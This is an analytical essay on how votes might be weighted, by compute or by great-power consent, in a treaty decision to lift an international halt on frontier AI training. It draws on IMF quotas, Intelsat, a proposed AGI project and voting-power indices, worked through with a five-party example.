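# Weighted votes and great-power consent in decisions to lift an international AI halt

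## The decision to lift a halt, and why votes on it might be unequal

An international halt on AI training is an agreement among states that forbids training above a set scale until the parties decide otherwise. The parties would need a rule for making the resumption decision, which is the decision to lift or loosen the halt. The rule could give every state an equal say, or it could favour some states, for instance by counting votes in proportion to computing power, by reserving seats for technologically advanced states, or by requiring the consent of both the United States and China.

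No international AI halt is in force as of December 2026, and nobody has ever had to decide whether to lift one. The evidence about AI consists of draft treaties by researchers and campaign groups. Evidence about how unequal votes work in practice comes from institutions with other purposes, such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to states in financial trouble, and the UN Security Council.

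### What a halt would restrict

Developers train an AI model by running very large amounts of data through it on thousands of specialised chips and adjusting it as they go. The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time, and a frontier state is one where developers train such models or could soon do so. A halt applies to frontier AI development and does not restrict ordinary computing.

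Most of the drafts set their thresholds in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary calculations such as multiplying two numbers. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published a draft agreement that would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring above 10²². According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, developers had by 2025 trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP each, over ten times the proposed ceiling. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Some proposals would require audits above the threshold, or move the work into a single international laboratory, rather than ban it.

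This measure is attractive partly because models trained with more arithmetic tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. It is also attractive because the arithmetic needs hardware that comes through a narrow supply chain. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and TSMC's machines come from one Dutch company, ASML. Inspectors can find and count chips much more easily than software.

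From here on, "compute" means how much arithmetic a stock of chips can do in a given time. The word can also refer to the total number of operations in a training run, measured in FLOP. The usual unit for a stock of chips is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip. MIRI's proposal would require states to move any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, roughly $500,000 of hardware in 2025, into monitored facilities. If votes on lifting a halt were weighted by compute, a state's H100-equivalents would determine how many votes it could cast.

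A fixed ceiling in FLOP permits more capable models every year, because improved algorithms get the same capability out of fewer operations. Drafters know this, and one proposal in the review by Scholefield and colleagues would have the parties meet at least annually in Geneva to revise the number. Other researchers want a revision every couple of months. A voting rule that makes every change difficult would therefore let the halt weaken slowly, because tightening the ceiling needs votes too.

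### What the parties would be deciding

The parties could lift a halt by ending the agreement, permitting a certain class of training runs, or raising the compute ceiling. Raising the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP in a technical annex would allow most of what the halt had stopped. MIRI's draft lets a technical body update such thresholds, subject to veto by a council that includes the United States and China. A rule that covered only formal repeal and left the annex to officials would miss the more likely route to resumption.

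The parties also could not rely on a test to decide when to lift a halt. One proposal would prohibit the riskiest development "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available", which leaves open who judges adequacy and how. Scholefield and colleagues call the evaluation of AI models an immature science. They cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. Two other authors would put the burden on developers to show that a system is safe, but concede that the full proof they would like is not possible in practice.

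Voting rules matter more when the right decision is uncertain. The economists Buchanan and Tullock made this point in *The Calculus of Consent*, their 1962 study of why people accept collective decisions. If everyone could easily determine the common good and acted to promote it, they observed in the chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*, there would be little reason for cumbersome procedures of collective choice. States deciding whether to lift a halt would meet neither condition, because they would disagree about the risk and some would profit from resuming far more than others.

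### The parts of a voting rule

Any rule for the decision must specify who votes and how much each vote counts. A state's vote weight is the share of all votes it may cast. The threshold is the share a proposal needs to pass. A state has a veto if it can stop a proposal alone, either because the treaty gives it that right or because its vote weight is large enough. The default is what happens if the states make no decision.

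This example illustrates these terms with five parties and invented shares of compute. Each party votes as a bloc, and its vote weight equals its share of compute. The last column is calculated by subtracting each party's share from the total, because a party can block alone when the other four together fall short of the threshold.

| Party | Vote weight (percent) | Has a veto if the threshold is above (percent) |
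|---|---|---|
| United States | 75 | 25 |
| China | 15 | 85 |
| European Union | 5 | 95 |
| Gulf states | 3 | 97 |
| All others | 2 | 98 |

Under a simple majority, the United States could lift the halt or keep it in place by itself. With a threshold of 90 percent, neither the United States nor China could lift the halt without the other. The blocs are a simplification, especially the last, which groups well over a hundred states that agree on little.

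Two treaties with identical voting articles can give a veto opposite effects, depending on what happens when a vote fails. If the halt has no end date, training stays forbidden after a failed vote, so a state with a veto can prolong the halt. If the halt lapses after, say, five years unless the parties renew it, a state with a veto can end it by blocking renewal.

*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014), a survey by two legal scholars, describes further choices. Drafters can sort states into chambers that must each approve a proposal, limit what a body may decide or whether its decisions bind, and set different rules for different kinds of decision. The last option is the obvious one for a halt. The parties might let a simple majority lower a ceiling and require much more to raise it.

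### What a stricter rule costs and what it protects

Posner and Sykes treat the choice of voting threshold as a tradeoff between two costs. Decision costs are the time and effort of getting enough states to agree, plus the benefits lost when good decisions don't pass. Exploitation costs are the losses a winning coalition can impose on the states it outvotes. A higher threshold raises decision costs, because more states must agree, and lowers exploitation costs, because fewer states can be outvoted. Buchanan and Tullock had earlier described much the same tradeoff for voters within a state.

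Suppose, with invented figures, that resuming would bring four of the five parties gains worth 100 in total and the fifth a loss of 10. Under unanimity, the fifth party can block the decision. The other four could pay it 10 and still come out ahead, but arranging payments between states is slow and expensive, and the fifth party has an incentive to ask for more, perhaps 50. Even a state that stands to gain can feign reluctance in the hope of a payment. Majority rule avoids these problems because the other four can outvote the fifth. But suppose three parties would gain a total of 30 and the other two would lose a total of 90. A majority could then pass a decision that leaves the group as a whole worse off, and a state that foresees this may refuse to join.

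This account needs amending for a halt, because a high threshold protects whichever states prefer the default, and those are not always the weak ones. If the halt continues by default, a unanimity rule fully protects a state that fears resumption but gives no protection to a state that wants to resume. Side payments also work badly here, because although states can compensate each other for lost trade or revenue, a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI might leave nobody able to pay.

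The difficulty of enforcement is also a reason for strict voting rules. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003) modeled votes among sovereign states that no outside power can force to comply, and found that unanimity is the best system in a wide range of cases. A halt would face this problem only when the vote is to continue it, because the states that lose must go on obeying the halt, and those that own the chips can break it. If the vote is to resume training, the states that opposed it have nothing to disobey, though they are exposed to what the others then train.

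Posner and Sykes find all the major voting systems unsatisfactory in some way, and they attribute this more to the difficulty of the design problem than to the selfishness of great powers. That seems right for lifting a halt too, since even well-meaning drafters would have to choose which kind of mistake to risk.

### How common unequal votes are

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, compiled data on 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. About 45 percent of them made ordinary decisions by majority with equal votes, 35 percent by unanimity and 20 percent by weighted votes. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, removed a few organisations and extended the data to 2014. Of their 264 organisations, 122 used majority rules, 94 unanimity and 48 weighted votes.

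In these figures, "majority" includes supermajorities, such as two thirds, and each organisation is counted once, under the rule that its highest body uses for regular business. Many organisations have stricter rules for exceptional matters. Lifting a halt would be highly exceptional, so the counts are only a guide to what states find normal.

In Blake and Payton's statistical analysis, banks and funds are 76 percentage points more likely to weight their votes, and organisations that regulate a commodity are 30 points more likely, while security organisations are 48 points more likely to require unanimity. The chance of a unanimity rule also falls with the number of founding members, from about one half with five to about a quarter with fifteen and close to zero beyond forty. A halt has features of several of these types, since it concerns security, would regulate a scarce good with few producers,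 and might begin with two members and end with a hundred. Precedent therefore gives no single answer, and the rule that suits the founders may stop working as others join.

### Why some states would ask for more votes, and others might agree

The usual explanation for weighted votes is bargaining strength. Some members are indispensable, such as the largest exporters in a commodity agreement or the main lenders to a bank. They can credibly threaten to stay out, and they ask for control in return for joining. In the five-party example, a halt without the United States would cover only a quarter of the world's compute, too little for an effective halt. With one vote per party, the European Union, the Gulf states and the rest, which together hold a tenth of the compute, could outvote the United States and China, so neither of those two would be likely to sign.

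This explains why frontier states could get more votes, but it doesn't show that they should. Blake and Payton note that states with little voting weight have little reason to comply with decisions they opposed and could not influence.

Weaker states have nonetheless joined such organisations many times, partly because they could leave. In the data of Daßler and colleagues, 41 percent of organisations with unanimity rules have a clause that lets members withdraw, against 57 percent of those with majority rules and 77 percent of those with weighted votes. A right to leave seems to substitute for a veto. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, a later essay by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, cites an adviser to the US State Department who argued that large states in the IMF showed restraint because they knew small ones could withdraw.

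The bargain would be a poor one for a state without frontier AI. A country can escape the IMF's decisions by leaving the IMF, but one that leaves a halt agreement in protest at resumption remains exposed to whatever AI systems the other parties train. If withdrawal offers no protection, such a state has more reason to insist on enough voting power to affect the decision.

### Holdings and status

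Unequal votes can be based on measures such as a state's finances or trade, or they can be assigned to particular states by name. The IMF and the World Bank weight votes mainly by financial measures, and commodity agreements weight them by exports and imports. These weights can change as the measures do, so any member can in principle gain votes. The founders of the Security Council instead gave five named states permanent seats and a veto, and there is no formula for reassigning the veto as states gain or lose power.

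Weighted votes and great-power consent are easy to confuse, partly because a large share of the votes can also produce a veto, as the table shows, and partly because Blake and Payton's weighted category covers any rule that gives some members more voting influence than others. For a halt, the two would soon diverge. If the Gulf states bought enough chips to overtake China, votes weighted by compute would shift toward them, but a treaty that required the consent of the United States and China by name would still require it.

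## Votes in proportion to holdings: the IMF quota model

The IMF has converted economic size into votes since 1944, and a halt that weighted votes by compute would have to convert chips into votes in a similar way. Each IMF member has a quota, a sum of money that governs most of its dealings with the organisation, including its number of votes. A formula suggests each member's share of total quotas, governments negotiate the actual quotas, and the IMF converts those into votes.

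### How a quota becomes a vote

The current formula dates from 2008. It has four variables, each expressed as a member's share of the world total (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, *A Challenging Imperative*, 2025).

| Variable | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.50 | Output over three years, 60 percent at market exchange rates and 40 percent adjusted for local prices |
| Openness | 0.30 | Current payments to and from other countries, averaged over five years |
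| Variability | 0.15 | How far foreign receipts and capital flows swing around their trend over 13 years |
| Reserves | 0.05 | Official reserves, such as foreign currency and gold, averaged over 12 months |

IMF staff multiply each share by its weight, add the results, raise the sum to the power of 0.95, and rescale so that all members' shares total 100:

Calculated share = (0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95, rescaled

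The exponent of 0.95 slightly narrows the gaps between members. If one member's weighted sum is 16 percent and another's is 1 percent, the ratio between them falls from 16 to 13.9. An exponent of 1 would leave the shares unchanged, and an exponent of 0 would make them all equal.

The calculated quota share is only advisory. The formula gives the United States 14.8 percent of quotas, but the country actually holds 17.4 percent. According to research that Colodenco and colleagues cite, the major economies reached a political agreement on their shares in 1944, and the drafters then chose variables and weights for the original formula that would reproduce those shares.

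An IMF member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of its quota. The SDR, or special drawing right, is a reserve asset that the IMF created and also uses as its unit of account. The IMF lists the US quota as SDR 82,994.2 million, which yields 829,942 votes. Every member also receives the same number of basic votes, a little under 1,500 each, which together make up 5.502 percent of total votes.

After this step the United States has 16.5 percent of the votes, Japan 6.14 percent and China 6.08 percent. Namibia, a small economy, has 0.04 percent of quotas and 0.07 percent of votes. China's share is oddly close to Japan's, since China's GDP is about five times as large when adjusted for local prices.

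Basic votes were 11.3 percent of the total when the IMF began and about 16 percent in the late 1950s, after many new members had joined, but only 2 percent just before the 2008 reform. Each member had a fixed 250 basic votes, so every quota increase diluted them. The reform made basic votes a fixed percentage of total votes instead. A halt treaty that offered small states basic votes would need to do the same, because the world's stock of chips can grow much faster than IMF quotas have, and chip production for ordinary computing would continue under a halt.

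According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*, major IMF decisions require 70 or 85 percent of the votes, depending on the issue. Changes to quotas need 85 percent. The United States is the only country that can block them alone, though the euro area and the United Kingdom could do so by voting together. When the threshold is 70 percent, the United States needs partners with at least another 13.5 percent of the votes to block a decision. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites evidence that US power is much greater than its share of the votes suggests.

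### What members pay for their votes

The IMF (2026) restated in April that a member's quota sets how much it must contribute, guides how much it can borrow, and determines its share of any general issue of new SDRs. A state that wants more votes must therefore commit more money to the IMF, and the members with the most say over loans are those whose money is at risk.

The US Treasury treats the country's quota as an interest-bearing reserve asset, so Ranck and Smith, in *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, expect an increase to need no large new budget outlay. The quota system suits lenders better than borrowers, because countries likely to need a loan tend to have small quotas, which limit both how much they can borrow and their influence over the terms. Colodenco and colleagues suggest separating votes from borrowing limits.

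Votes based on compute would not be tied to contributions to a common fund, as IMF votes are. Companies buy chips for their own use and keep the income, so their home state would gain votes as a by-product without owing the other parties anything. The votes wouldn't match the risk either. Losses from a bad loan fall mostly on the members that financed the IMF, whereas a bad decision to lift the halt could harm every country, including those with no chips.

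Drafters could create a link by charging each state a fee per H100-equivalent and spending the money on inspections, although the fee would probably be small compared with the cost of the chips. Or they could count only chips in monitored facilities, like those in MIRI's draft, toward a state's votes. The second option seems better to me in one respect, because a state that hid chips would lose votes.

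 Under either scheme a state could still buy chips in order to gain votes.

### Why the weights rarely change

The IMF's Board of Governors must review quotas at least every five years. Of the 16 reviews so far, nine raised quotas, and on average about 70 percent of the increase went to members in proportion to their existing quotas. Distributing an increase this way gives the IMF more money without changing any member's share. Members last agreed to change the shares in 2010, but the change took effect only in 2016, largely because the US administration and Congress took five years to agree on it.

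The 16th review, which ended in December 2023, left the shares unchanged because every quota was to rise by 50 percent. Governors with 92.86 percent of the votes approved the increase, which required 85 percent (IMF 2023). But the IMF cannot put it into effect until members with 85 percent of total quotas have also consented in writing. The United States has 17.4 percent of quotas, so it can delay the increase for every member just by not consenting.

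The IMF's Executive Board has repeatedly extended the deadline for members to consent to the quota increase, in May 2026 to 15 November, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that in mid-October the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the administration was still working to secure congressional approval. US consent has been delayed even though the administration supports the increase and it would not reduce the US voting share.

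A real redistribution would be much harder. Colodenco and colleagues calculate that if members applied the 2008 formula strictly to all quotas, the US share of votes would fall to 13.99 percent and China's would rise to 13.84 percent. The United States would then lose its veto over quota changes, but it can use that veto to block the redistribution. Colodenco and colleagues cite the economist Paulo Nogueira Batista, who says veto power is used this way.

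Strict use of the formula would not help poor countries either. It would cut the combined quota share of the poorest quarter of members from 3.44 to 2.85 percent. Because the formula follows economic size, it favors countries whose economies have grown, which in recent decades has mostly meant China.

Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques, in *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*, recommend a formula with 85 percent of the weight on GDP, 15 percent on variability, and a stronger compression exponent of 0.903. Even in proposing reform, they require any feasible formula to keep the United States above 15 percent of the votes and China below it, so that the United States keeps its veto and China does not gain one. They find that basic votes could rise to 14.3 percent of the total before the United States lost its veto.

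Governments had meant to develop ways to redistribute quota shares, including a new formula, by June 2025. The committee of finance ministers that guides the IMF then postponed the work to spring 2026 and reduced it to a set of principles, according to Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC chair statement analysis Spring Meetings 2025* (2025). The result was the Diriyah Guiding Principles of April 2026. Their preamble says that "views differ" on whether the 2008 formula is still simple, broadly acceptable, workable with available data and consistent with the several roles of quotas. Members agreed to work on a new formula, protect the poorest members' shares, and avoid "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review.

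Gradual change may be tolerable when votes are based on GDP, but a country's share of the world's compute could change much faster. Drafters of a halt could let votes follow compute automatically, but then no state could know when it signed who would hold a veto a few years later. They could instead require the parties to vote on new weights, but the IMF's experience suggests that states with a veto would block them.

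### A compute quota for the five parties

The IMF's method is easy to apply to the invented shares of compute in the five-party example, and its first step is unnecessary because there is only one variable. The table shows the results of raising each party's share to the power of 0.95, as the IMF does, or taking its square root (an exponent of 0.5), and then rescaling the totals to 100. It leaves out basic votes for now.

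| Party | Share of compute (percent) | Votes with exponent 0.95 (percent) | Votes with square root (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75 | 72.9 | 48.3 |
| China | 15 | 15.8 | 21.6 |
| European Union | 5 | 5.6 | 12.5 |
| Gulf states | 3 | 3.4 | 9.7 |
| All others | 2 | 2.3 | 7.9 |

The exponent in the IMF's quota formula, which reduces the shares of the largest members, would have little effect here because compute is so concentrated. The United States is the largest IMF member, with about a sixth of the votes. If votes were based on compute, it would have nearly three quarters even after the exponent was applied, and could lift the halt alone under a 70 percent threshold. The exponent would have to fall to about 0.53 for the United States to lose its majority.

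With square-root weighting and a 70 percent threshold, the United States and China together would hold 69.96 percent of the votes, just short of what they need to lift the halt. The United States, the European Union and the Gulf states would hold 70.5 percent and could lift it over China's objection. This difference comes from the arithmetic rather than from any principle, and small changes in the shares would reverse it.

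China's veto under an 85 percent threshold is equally fragile. If votes were proportional to compute, China would have 15 percent, just short of a veto. The 0.95 exponent, meant to help smaller members, raises its share to 15.8 percent, enough for a veto.

Basic votes can remove that veto. Suppose "all others" consists of 150 separate member states with equal amounts of compute, and all 154 members share basic votes equally, with these making up 5.502 percent of total votes as in the IMF. China then has 14.9 percent of the total, too little for a veto. The United States has 68.5 percent, and the 150 states together have 8.2 percent.

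Counting states separately matters far more if votes are proportional to the square root of compute. Even without basic votes, the same 150 states would hold 51.2 percent of the votes with 2 percent of the compute, and the United States would drop to 25.6 percent. Any exponent below 1 gives a group more votes if its members vote separately than if they vote as one, and the effect grows as the exponent falls. The European Union would therefore have an obvious reason to ask for 27 separate quotas. Agreeing on a square root would settle very little unless negotiators had first agreed on who counts as a member.

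### Votes tied to investment: Intelsat and a proposed AGI project

Intelsat, an organisation that Western governments founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system, based each member's votes on how much it used such communications. These details come from *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey by the research organisation Forethought. The survey draws partly on conversations with language models, so its figures are less certain than those for the IMF.

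Under the interim agreements, which lasted until 1973, votes depended on international telephone traffic and long-distance domestic traffic. New members could take at most 17 percent of the votes between them, which guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 percent. But a majority wasn't enough for 14 kinds of important decision, such as budgets and satellite launches. These needed unanimity or, failing that, the United States plus members with another 12.5 percent, which had to include some European votes. After 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent for some of these decisions. The United States could get that many votes without Europe, so European members could delay those decisions but not block them indefinitely.

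If votes matched the five parties' unadjusted shares of compute, Intelsat's rule would at first require China's consent to lift a halt, because the three parties other than the United States and China have only 10 percent between them. After 60 days, their 10 percent would be enough for the United States to proceed without China. A two-month veto might be useful if the dispute were over evidence that inspectors could gather in that time, but it would not reassure a government that expected to remain opposed.

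Permanent agreements replaced the interim ones in 1973. They based votes on use of Intelsat's system and capped the US share at 40 percent. According to Forethought, the United States could have built a satellite system alone, but it accepted less control to gain the public-relations benefit of an international organisation.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project, modeled on Intelsat, to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. This is not a halt, but members would agree not to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project without its approval.

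Members would have votes in proportion to their shares in the project. The United States would hold 52 percent, and eight other founders, including the United Kingdom, Japan and the Netherlands, would hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that comply with the project's restrictions, half of it divided equally and half by population. Other members could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. China and companies could also buy shares, but companies would get no votes.

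The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes, and the main text of the proposal also requires the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this second requirement. Under that draft, the United States and the other founders could outvote everyone else on major decisions, because together they hold 67 percent of the votes, just over two thirds. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and their shares dropped out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent, and could make major decisions alone too.

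Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the proposal, concedes that the arrangement underrepresents most of the world's population. It argues that this is necessary for feasibility because the project needs the United States, which would not accept less influence. The author has also become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable.

Both schemes tie votes to a shared enterprise. Intelsat's members used its satellites, and investors in the AGI project would share its profits. A halt produces nothing to sell, so states would have little reason to buy equity in it. Requiring them to pay would work more like a tax.

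Both also provide for renegotiation. The AGI project's founding treaty would be interim, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A similar clause in a halt agreement would have to take effect before the decision to resume, since new voting weights would be of little use to a state once the others had resumed training.

In Forethought's draft, the decision closest to lifting a halt is a change to the 10²⁷ FLOP threshold. The draft leaves this change to the project and does not list it as a major decision, though it does list treaty amendments. If changing the threshold counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could raise it alone with its 52 percent of the vote.

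## Why a share of the votes is not a share of the power

In Forethought's proposed AGI project, the members other than the United States would have a combined vote weight, or share of the votes, of 48 percent, but they could not change the outcome of an ordinary decision. Voting power is how often a state's vote changes the outcome, so theirs would be zero on those decisions. The IMF uses "voting power" to mean a member's share of the votes, so the figures it publishes under that name are vote weights.

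A state that looks only at vote weights when negotiating over a halt could accept a share of the votes that gives it no power. The two common mathematical measures of voting power both start from the sets of states that can pass a proposal.

### How to count voting power

In this literature, a coalition is any set of states that vote yes, whether or not they have agreed to vote together. It wins if its votes reach the threshold. A member of a winning coalition is critical if the coalition would lose without it.

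The Penrose–Banzhaf measure counts how often a state is critical. With n states, the states other than i can split between yes and no in 2^(n−1) ways. If state i is critical in cᵢ winning coalitions, then:

Penrose–Banzhaf measure of state i = cᵢ / 2^(n−1)

This is the probability that state i's vote decides the matter if all the other states vote at random, independently and with equal chances of yes and no. Analysts often divide by the sum of all the states' counts instead, so that the results add up to 100 percent:

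Normalised Banzhaf index of state i = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed the measure in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965, according to *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004). Penrose started from a state's chance of being on the winning side, which equals one half plus half of the measure, so a state with no power still gets its way half the time, by luck.

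The Shapley–Shubik index, which the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, puts the states in a random order and has them vote yes one after another. The state whose votes bring the total up to the threshold is pivotal. Its index is the share of all n! orders in which it is pivotal. The same number comes from adding up, for every losing coalition S that state i would turn into a winning one,

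s! (n − s − 1)! / n!

where s is the number of states in S.

### The five parties at different thresholds

In the five-party example, the United States has 75 percent of the votes, China 15, the European Union 5, the Gulf states 3 and all others 2. At any threshold up to 75 percent, the United States has all the power on either index.

At 80 percent, the United States needs partners with at least 5 percent. Thirteen coalitions can lift the halt, and every one includes the United States.

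| Partners of the United States | Total votes (percent) | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| China | 90 | United States, China |
| EU | 80 | United States, EU |
| Gulf, others | 80 | United States, Gulf, others |
| China, EU | 95 | United States |
| China, Gulf | 93 | United States, China |
| China, others | 92 | United States, China |
| EU, Gulf | 83 | United States, EU |
| EU, others | 82 | United States, EU |
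| China, EU, Gulf | 98 | United States |
| China, EU, others | 97 | United States |
| China, Gulf, others | 95 | United States |
| EU, Gulf, others | 85 | United States |
| All four | 100 | United States |

The last column contains 21 entries: 13 for the United States, three each for China and the European Union, and one each for the Gulf states and all others. The normalised Banzhaf shares are therefore 13/21, 3/21, 3/21, 1/21 and 1/21. China's 15 votes give it no more power than the European Union's 5, because either party is enough to complete a winning coalition with the United States.

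The Shapley–Shubik index ranks the parties the same way. Five parties can line up in 120 orders. China is pivotal in the six orders that begin with the United States and then China. It is also pivotal when it comes third, after the United States and the Gulf states in either order (four orders) or after the United States and "all others" in either order (four more). That gives China 14 orders, and the European Union also has 14. The Gulf states and "all others" are pivotal in four orders each, which leaves 84 for the United States.

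The next table gives the shares of power at several thresholds, with the normalised Banzhaf index first and the Shapley–Shubik index second.

| Threshold (percent) | United States | China | EU | Gulf states | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 78 | 70 / 75 | 10 / 8 | 10 / 8 | 10 / 8 | 0 / 0 |
| 80 | 62 / 70 | 14 / 12 | 14 / 12 | 5 / 3 | 5 / 3 |
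| 85 | 47 / 55 | 37 / 30 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
| 88 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |

At 88 percent, or any other threshold above 85 and up to 90 percent, a proposal passes exactly when the United States and China both support it. The weighted vote then has the same effect as dual-key consent, a rule that nothing passes unless two named states both agree, but the treaty need not name either state. The European Union, the Gulf states and all others would still cast a tenth of the votes, but those votes could not change the result.

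A stricter threshold does not reliably help small parties. The European Union has some power at a threshold of 85 percent, none at 88 and an equal share at 100. Small changes in compute have similarly uneven effects. If one percentage point of compute moved from the United States to China while the threshold stayed at 80 percent, the United States and the European Union could no longer reach the threshold together, and China's probability of deciding the vote would rise from 3/16 to 5/16.

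### Luxembourg and the IMF

The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, gave Luxembourg, one of its founders, a vote that could never change the outcome. From 1958 to 1972, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each in its Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could be decisive only if the other members in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because each of them had an even number. The Mathematics Democracy Institute counts 42 instances in which a winning coalition would lose if a particular member left: ten for each of the three largest states, six each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and none for Luxembourg.

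On paper, Luxembourg had done well, since West Germany had about 160 times its population but only four times its votes, as Numbers and Shapes' *Voting power* points out. The same problem arises in the five-party example with a 78 percent threshold. All other states together hold 2 percent of the votes, but the United States is always either at least 3 points short of the threshold or already past it with a partner's help. Well over a hundred states would therefore have no influence, and their vote weight would not show this.

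Leech (2002), in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, calculated Banzhaf indices of voting power for all 178 countries that were IMF members in 1999. With a 50 percent threshold, the United States had 17.55 percent of the votes but 25.4 percent of the power, and every other member had slightly less power than its share of the votes. With the 85 percent threshold used for major decisions, the US share of power fell to 3.573 percent, almost the same as Japan's 3.565 percent, because nearly every winning coalition then needs all the large members.

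Newer IMF figures in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* show the same pattern. The United States has 16.49 percent of the votes. It has 23.26 percent of the power when the threshold for a decision is 50 percent, but only 2.90 percent when the threshold is 85 percent, the same share as Japan, China and Germany each have. Power matches vote weight most closely at a threshold of 58 or 59 percent, so the IMF could correct most of the distortion by changing the threshold, without renegotiating anyone's votes.

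That remedy depends on having many members and no dominant one. A standard formula for the best threshold adds one to the square root of the sum of the squared vote weights, then halves the result. It gives about 61 percent for the IMF. For the five parties it gives 88 percent, and at that threshold three of them have no power.

A country's voting power can also rise when its vote weight falls. The same study cites earlier research on an IMF reform that reduced the vote weight of 38 countries but increased their voting power on the Banzhaf index. A treaty that recalculated votes as compute moved between states could have similar effects.

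### The power to lift a halt and the power to keep it

A single index combines two abilities that a vote on lifting a halt would separate. If the halt continues by default, a state that wants to resume training needs to turn a losing coalition into a winning one. A state that fears resumption needs to do the reverse. The sociologist James Coleman defined measures of both in 1971, along with a measure for the voting body as a whole. Let W be the number of winning coalitions among the 2^n possible ones:

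Power of the body to act = W / 2^n

Power of state i to prevent action = cᵢ / W

Power of state i to initiate action = cᵢ / (2^n − W)

"Initiate" here means supplying the votes that make a proposal pass. It doesn't include the right to propose. For the five parties, which can divide in 32 ways, the results in percent are:

| Threshold | Body's power to act | US: prevent / initiate | China: prevent / initiate | EU: prevent / initiate |
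|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 50 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 80 | 41 | 100 / 68 | 23 / 16 | 23 / 16 |
| 88 | 25 | 100 / 33 | 100 / 33 | 0 / 0 |
| 100 | 3 | 100 / 3 | 100 / 3 | 100 / 3 |

The United States has a veto in every row, so a higher threshold does not increase its ability to keep the halt in place, but steadily reduces its ability to lift it. When the threshold rises from 80 to 88 percent, China gains on both measures at the expense of the other four.

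The normalised index would hide much of this. It would give each of the five parties 20 percent of the power whether the rule required all five to agree to lift the halt or let any one of them lift it. A state worried about resumption could block it alone under the first rule, but could not stop another party from lifting the halt under the second.

In Leech's figures for the IMF, raising the voting threshold from 50 to 85 percent almost eliminates the power to initiate. At 50 percent, the United States scores 76 percent on both the power to initiate and the power to prevent, and Japan scores 17 percent on both. At 85 percent, the US power to prevent rises to 100 percent and Japan's to 99.8 percent, but each country's power to initiate falls to about 0.001 percent.

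The United States wanted a four-fifths majority for major IMF decisions so that it would have a veto. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation in the negotiations that created the IMF, warned in 1943 that the rule would hinder changes the United States wanted as much as changes it opposed. Leech sides with Keynes and recommends simple majorities for every decision.

The recommendation doesn't apply easily to lifting a halt. Leech values a body's ability to act, but also notes that some constitutions make decisions difficult on purpose, to protect minorities or force reconsideration. Many supporters of a halt would want the decision to resume to be difficult too. A government that expected to want to resume soon would have reason to prefer a lower threshold, even if it already had a veto.

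### What the indices leave out

Neither index accounts for what states want. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, objected that this makes the indices misleading, and that they also leave out the strategic effects of procedure, especially the power to set the agenda.

Parties' preferences can greatly change their power even when their shares of the votes stay the same. Suppose the Gulf states depended on the United States for chips and always voted with it. Together they would hold 78 percent of the votes, so any one other party could bring them to an 80 percent threshold. China's chance of deciding the vote would fall from 3/16 to 1/8, while that of the "all others" group would double from 1/16 to 1/8.

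Grouping matters even more under the square-root version of the compute quota, where 150 small states hold just over half of the votes between them, about twice as many as the United States. If every state votes independently under a simple majority, the small states largely cancel one another out, and the United States is critical in about 93 percent of possible votes. If the 150 small states vote as a bloc, they have a majority and the United States has no power.

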